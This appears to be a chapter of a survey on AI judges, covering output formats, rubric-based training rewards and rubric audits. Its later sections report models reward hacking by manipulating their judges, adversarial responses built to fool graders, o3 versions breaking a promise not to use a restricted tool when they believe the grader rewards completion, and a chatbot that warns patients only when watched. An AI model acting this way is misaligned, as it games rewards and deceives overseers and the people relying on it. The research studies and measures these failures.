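*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. In six open models, the request lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks by an average of 3.9 points, while enforcement accounted for 1.6. Most of the loss disappeared when the model answered freely and then converted its answer in a second step. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or no accuracy when the prompt only requested a format. But enforcing XML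 cut GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on mathematics by 59 points, while enforcing JSON slightly raised it.

Other results are just as mixed. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, and an experiment in which strict enforcement made every reply valid but lowered accuracy by up to 8.7 points. As a compromise, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) propose letting the model reason freely until it produces a trigger token, then enforcing the format.

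These experiments tested models that answer questions, not judges. Choosing between A and B resembles classification, so a strict format may do little harm when the better response is obvious. Checking a calculation in a response is closer to the reasoning tasks, so a judge should probably be able to write out its reasoning before it fills in the fields.

### What is known about judges

Few studies directly test how structured output affects judges. Vaugrante and Hagendorff varied the prompt, the scale and the model, but every judge replied in JSON. Ayyagari used both free text and enforced JSON. The same judge's verdicts varied between identical runs in both formats, but the comparison didn't measure accuracy.

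*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines how the output format affects processing inside the judge model. In one experiment, the researchers copied a judge's internal activations from a five-star rating prompt into a prompt that asked for a category. On one dataset, this switched the verdict to the positive category in 99% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, but in only 4% for Llama 3.1 8B. They conclude that a format-specific stage determines whether the model's judgement reaches the output. The low rate for Llama could also mean that it represents the judgement differently under each format.

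The range of permitted verdicts has a clearer effect. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges grade the same 15,406 responses in five formats. When the judges could only accept or reject a response, two or more responses tied for first place on 77% to 78% of questions. With scores from 0 to 100, this happened on 40% to 47% of questions. When responses tie, a program that must pick one chooses at random among them.

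Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) write in *GIM* that structured output mitigates verbosity and position bias in judges, and cite earlier work. Their own comparison of five judges can't confirm this, because all five used structured output. The judges' scores correlated at 0.92 on average, and their leniency differed by up to 8.2 percentage points. A fixed format can keep a judge's own reply short, but that doesn't stop the judge from preferring the longer of two responses. Villuri and colleagues' results suggest that one kind of structured output, a single forced token, can make position bias look worse.

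### What to record

A hospital that runs an AI judge should count unreadable verdicts before any retry and report them separately for each judge and prompt. Ayyagari stopped a run if more than 1% of its verdicts were unreadable. The hospital should also count retries separately, because a judge may fail most often on the hardest pairs, and a successful retry hides those failures.

Unreadable verdicts should stay marked as missing. Suppose the hospital compares two chatbots on 1,000 questions and can read 940 of the verdicts, of which the new chatbot wins 520, or 55%. Its win rate over all 1,000 questions would be 52% if it had lost the 60 missing comparisons and 58% if it had won them, so it leads either way. A program that entered A for every missing verdict would have produced a single figure that hid this uncertainty.

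The hospital should also record how often the verdict comes before the explanation in the replies, whatever the prompt says. If it reads probabilities, it needs to know how often the judge's most likely first token is a verdict. Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting this rate alongside any figure for position bias. Gondara and colleagues recommend also publishing the exact format and the rule for choosing tokens.

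The raw replies are also worth keeping. Kurt could recount Tam and colleagues' answers because they had published 12 gigabytes of experimental data, whereas Yang and colleagues would have to rerun their debates to find out how many of the first-round A verdicts were defaults.

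## Whether the grades hold up when a model is trained on them

In training, the judge's grades change what the model writes next, whereas the responses in a fixed benchmark stay the same whatever the judge rewards. The model responds to each question several times, the judge grades the responses, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Repeating this over many rounds amounts to searching for whatever the judge scores highly.

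A rubric flaw that hardly affects benchmark scores can therefore have a large effect in training. Suppose a hospital's rubric rewards a warning about bleeding and a reassuring tone, but doesn't penalize contradicting the warning. Perhaps one ordinary response in 200 warns of bleeding and then tells the user not to worry, so the omission barely changes a chatbot's benchmark score. In training, such responses earn full marks on both criteria, so the model learns to write more of them, which researchers call reward hacking.

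GRPO, a common training algorithm, can magnify small differences between grades. It compares the reward for each response, $r_i$, with the rewards for the model's other responses to the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Training makes a response more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If a judge scores every response too high by the same amount, training is unaffected because the mean rises too. But if 15 of 16 responses score 0.60 and the last scores 0.61, the last gets an $A_i$ of nearly 4, the same as if it had scored 0.90. A judge's slight preference for long answers can therefore have a large effect when the responses are otherwise equal. The responses are often close in quality because one model writes them all, and Feng and colleagues found that judges are far less consistent on such pairs.

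Of the three instructions, these training experiments directly tested only explicit criteria. The evidence on explanations comes from reasoning models, and the evidence on preference strength comes from a system whose developers didn't test its graded scale separately.

### Turning a rubric into a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Each question had its own rubric, and they turned the grades into rewards in two ways. In the first, the judge checks each criterion separately, and a program divides the weight of the criteria met by the weight of all the criteria, as in HealthBench's formula but without negative points. The weight is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a common pitfall. If a rubric had one essential, one important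 and one optional criterion, a response that met only the essential and optional ones would get 1.3 / 2.0, or 0.65. In the second method, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10.

The single rating gave better results overall. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of rubrics, notes that a single rating hides how much each criterion contributed, which makes the reward harder to audit. Badly worded criteria may have hurt the weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrased pitfalls so that meeting one earns points, but a pitfall in their sample medical rubric begins "Does not mention the risks". A judge that took this literally would reward a response for leaving out the risks.

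To see whether the criteria helped, the researchers trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others. The judge gave a single rating in every case.

| What the judge saw besides the question and response | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
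| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Rubrics raised the score by 8 to 12 percentage points. A reference answer alone raised it by almost 8, so much of the benefit came from giving the judge some idea of what a good answer contains. The weights mattered less. In a related comparison, the score was 37.2% with importance labels and 38.8% without them.

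These gains are probably somewhat inflated. HealthBench scores responses against rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. A model that had learned to meet rubrics as GPT-4o-mini applies them would score well even if a stricter judge would grade it lower. In the main experiments, rubrics beat the plain rating by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, but by only 7% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

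### The same rubric with different judges

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) estimate that inflation in *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions and rubrics, then used two judges to grade the trained models on HealthBench's English conversations. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini as its judge scored 33.9% when graded by GPT-4o-mini and 30.8% when graded by GLM-5.3-Flash. The model trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 33.8% and 33.2%, respectively. Using the same judge for training and testing therefore seems to have added two or three points.

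The study's main purpose was to combine two judges. Each judge rates a response from 1 to 5, and a program reads the probability of each rating, computes the mean and variance, and gives the judge a weight of 1 / (1 + variance). A judge that puts all its probability on 4 gets a weight of 1, while one that puts half on 1 and half on 5 gets 0.2. The researchers also tried a filter for responses on which the judges' ratings differ by more than 30% of the scale. Such a response receives the average reward of the others in its group, so it has no effect on training.

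| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No training | 25.7% |
| One judge (range over five judges) | 29.6–33.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek, plain average | 30.7% |
| The same pair with the filter | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by probability | 33.0% |
| The same pair with the filter | 36.4% |

Probability weighting alone did slightly worse than either of its two judges by itself, possibly because a judge can be confidently wrong. In a later run, an essential criterion required the response to say that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden. The response argued the opposite, yet GPT-4o-mini's mean rating was 4.99 out of 5, while a newer DeepSeek model's was 1.96. A mean of 4.99 shows almost no uncertainty, so the weighting can't reduce GPT-4o-mini's influence, but the filter removes the response.

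The filter's benefit is less certain than the table suggests, because the HealthBench results seem to come from one training run per condition. On a subset of 1,000 questions, the model trained with the Gemini and DeepSeek pair as judges scored 31.4% without the filter, 33.0% when the filter removed 5% of responses and 27.3% when it removed 2%. Removing 2% of responses is unlikely to lower the score by four points, so chance differences between runs are probably large. On GPQA Diamond, where the researchers averaged five runs, the best combination's lead over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

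They also trained models with pairwise judges, again using the 1,000-question subset, on which the untrained model scored 26.6%.

| Judge | Rating with a rubric | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.6% | 31.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.7% | 30.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 31.0% | 17.2% |

A separate pairwise run with Gemini, labelled "no rubric", scored 24.6%. The paper describes all the pairwise judges as working without a rubric, but its published prompt includes one. If the prompt is correct, the rubric made Gemini's comparisons less useful for training. The study has no plain ratings without a rubric, so it can't confirm the gain that Gunjal and colleagues reported.

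Training also made responses much longer. Their average length on the subset was 1,610 characters before training and 3,016 to 4,742 after training with four of the single judges. Adding a length penalty to GPT-4o-mini's rewards kept the average to 1,815 characters, and the score was 31.4%, compared with 29.6% without the penalty.

### When the rubric leaves something out

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of reward hacking. The training judge may mark criteria as met when better judges would not, or the rubric may omit something important. A stronger training judge greatly reduced the first problem but didn't solve the second. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

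This supports the argument that a judge with a short prompt can notice what the rubric's author forgot. But the judges without a rubric may have had their own biases, and only human graders could show which model was better.

A developer can look for the first problem during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading the model's responses every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. A constant gap between their scores may just mean one judge is stricter, but a widening gap suggests the model is learning to exploit the training judge. If both judges use the same rubric, though, their scores won't show what the rubric omits, so the hospital would also need a pharmacist, or a judge without the rubric, to compare responses from before and after training.

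### High agreement and bad rewards

A judge's agreement with a trusted grader is a poor guide to how well it works for training other models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, treated gpt-oss-120b's scores as correct and trained smaller Qwen3 judges on them. They then used the small judges to train other models and had gpt-oss-120b grade the results. The table gives each small judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, before the judge was used to train other models.

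| Small judge | Agreement | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Fell by the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Fell by the end |
| 8B, reasoning, trained only on gpt-oss-120b's scores | 0.860 | Stayed low |
| 4B, reasoning, also trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 0.859 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning, also trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 0.893 | Rose |

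The rubrics, which gpt-oss-120b wrote for each question, improved agreement but didn't prevent reward hacking. The judge with the highest agreement gave worse rewards than the one with the lowest.

When the researchers read the responses, they found that even the models that seemed to succeed were reward hacking. They had learned to manipulate the judge instead of doing the task. The small judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, so they may have shared its weaknesses. The manipulation also worked on GPT-4.1, which compared responses in pairs on a version of Arena-Hard and preferred a model based on Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of their creative-writing comparisons. Liu, Yu and colleagues rewrote gpt-oss-120b's prompt to catch the manipulation, but the judge still missed it. A longer grading prompt therefore doesn't replace having people read responses from late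 in training.

This is also the closest evidence on whether explanations help. Judges that learned to reason for longer gave better rewards, at least by gpt-oss-120b's scores. Judges that averaged 43 tokens of reasoning led to more severe reward hacking than those that averaged 200. But these were reasoning models trained for the purpose, not ordinary judges told to explain before the verdict. Gunjal and colleagues' judge prompts asked only for a rating, and Liu, Harrington and colleagues' prompts forbade an explanation. None of the three teams tested whether asking for an explanation improves the reward.

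### Rewards from graded comparisons

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, use preference strength in training. Their judge lists the differences between two responses, writes weighted criteria that fit those differences, and gives a verdict on each criterion from −2 (clearly worse) to 2 (clearly better). A program outside the judge then computes the weighted average:

$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

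Suppose the judge compares A with B in the warfarin pair. It gives A a 2 on accuracy, which has a weight of 3, and −1 on detail and layout, which each have a weight of 2. The result is (6 − 2 − 2) / 7, or 0.29, in favour of A. If the program counted only which response won each criterion, the result would be (3 − 2 − 2) / 7, or −0.14, in favour of B.

Comparing every pair of responses during training would take a lot of compute, so the system picks one response to each question at random and compares the others with it. For 16 responses, this takes 15 comparisons instead of 120. A program also adds or subtracts points for requirements it can check directly, such as a word limit.

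Models trained in three ways had these average scores on five benchmarks:

| Source of the reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional reward model | 68.4 |
| Same rubric principles, scoring each response alone | 69.4 |
| Full system, comparing responses | 71.3 |

Most of the full system's gain over the reward model came from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4, while the score on EQ-Bench fell by a point. The first comparison also replaced a conventional reward model with a 235-billion-parameter judge, so it can't isolate the effect of the criteria. The second suggests that comparisons help, but the researchers didn't train a model with only "worse", "equal" and "better" on each criterion, so the five-step scale may have contributed nothing.

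Writing new criteria for every pair also conflicts with Feng and colleagues' advice to fix the rubric for each question. On RewardBench 2, Jia and colleagues' judge was right 90.7% of the time with criteria written for the pair and 86.2% with criteria based on the question alone. This supports writing criteria for each pair in single comparisons, but in training the judge may reward two responses to the same question under different criteria.

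### Auditing a rubric before training

A developer can look for weaknesses in a rubric before training. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, audit a rubric's structure, reliability, fit with human preferences and resistance to exploitation. Three models check the structure, including whether each criterion measures only one behaviour. To assess reliability, the researchers measure how much judges agree and whether grades change when they repeat the test or reword the rubric.

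To test resistance to exploitation, one model tries to write responses that score highly on a criterion while defeating its purpose. A judge scores each response from 0 to 10, and another model, which doesn't see the score, decides whether the response really defeats the purpose. The exploitation rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge 7]\, V_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the judge's score and $V_i$ is 1 for a confirmed exploit and 0 otherwise. Only responses that both fool the judge and violate the criterion's purpose count.

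The table shows the results for four sets of rubrics, which different methods had produced automatically.

| Source of the rubrics | Agreement between judges (alpha) | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.582 | 33.0% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.558 | 51.7% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 0.531 | 46.4% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.319 | 29.7% |

Judges can thus agree closely on a rubric that is easy to exploit. Roy and colleagues think the specific wording of their criteria made them more vulnerable by giving the attacking model a precise target, but they responded by making the wording even more explicit, for instance by stating what should not earn credit. This cut the exploitation rate to 36.0%, while agreement between judges fell only to 0.519. The rubric's accuracy in predicting human preferences hardly changed, from 65.0% to 64.9%, so a test on ordinary pairs would not have shown the improvement.

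The rates are approximate, since human annotators confirmed only 73% of the exploits that the checking model identified in a sample. Roy and colleagues didn't train a model on the repaired rubrics. A model can keep adapting to the judge during training, so a rubric that withstands 500 attacks per criterion may still fail.

### Learning what the grader wants

Training can also teach a model to pay attention to the grader itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

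In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but couldn't finish the task without it. A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across a set of coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader, though the trend varied between tests.

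The same problem could arise with a rubric for medical advice, though the experiment didn't test one. A chatbot might warn about bleeding because it believes a grader checks for the warning, and omit the warning when it believes nobody is checking. Its responses during training would look the same as those of a chatbot that gives the warning to protect the patient, so even a perfect judge with a complete rubric would give both the same reward.
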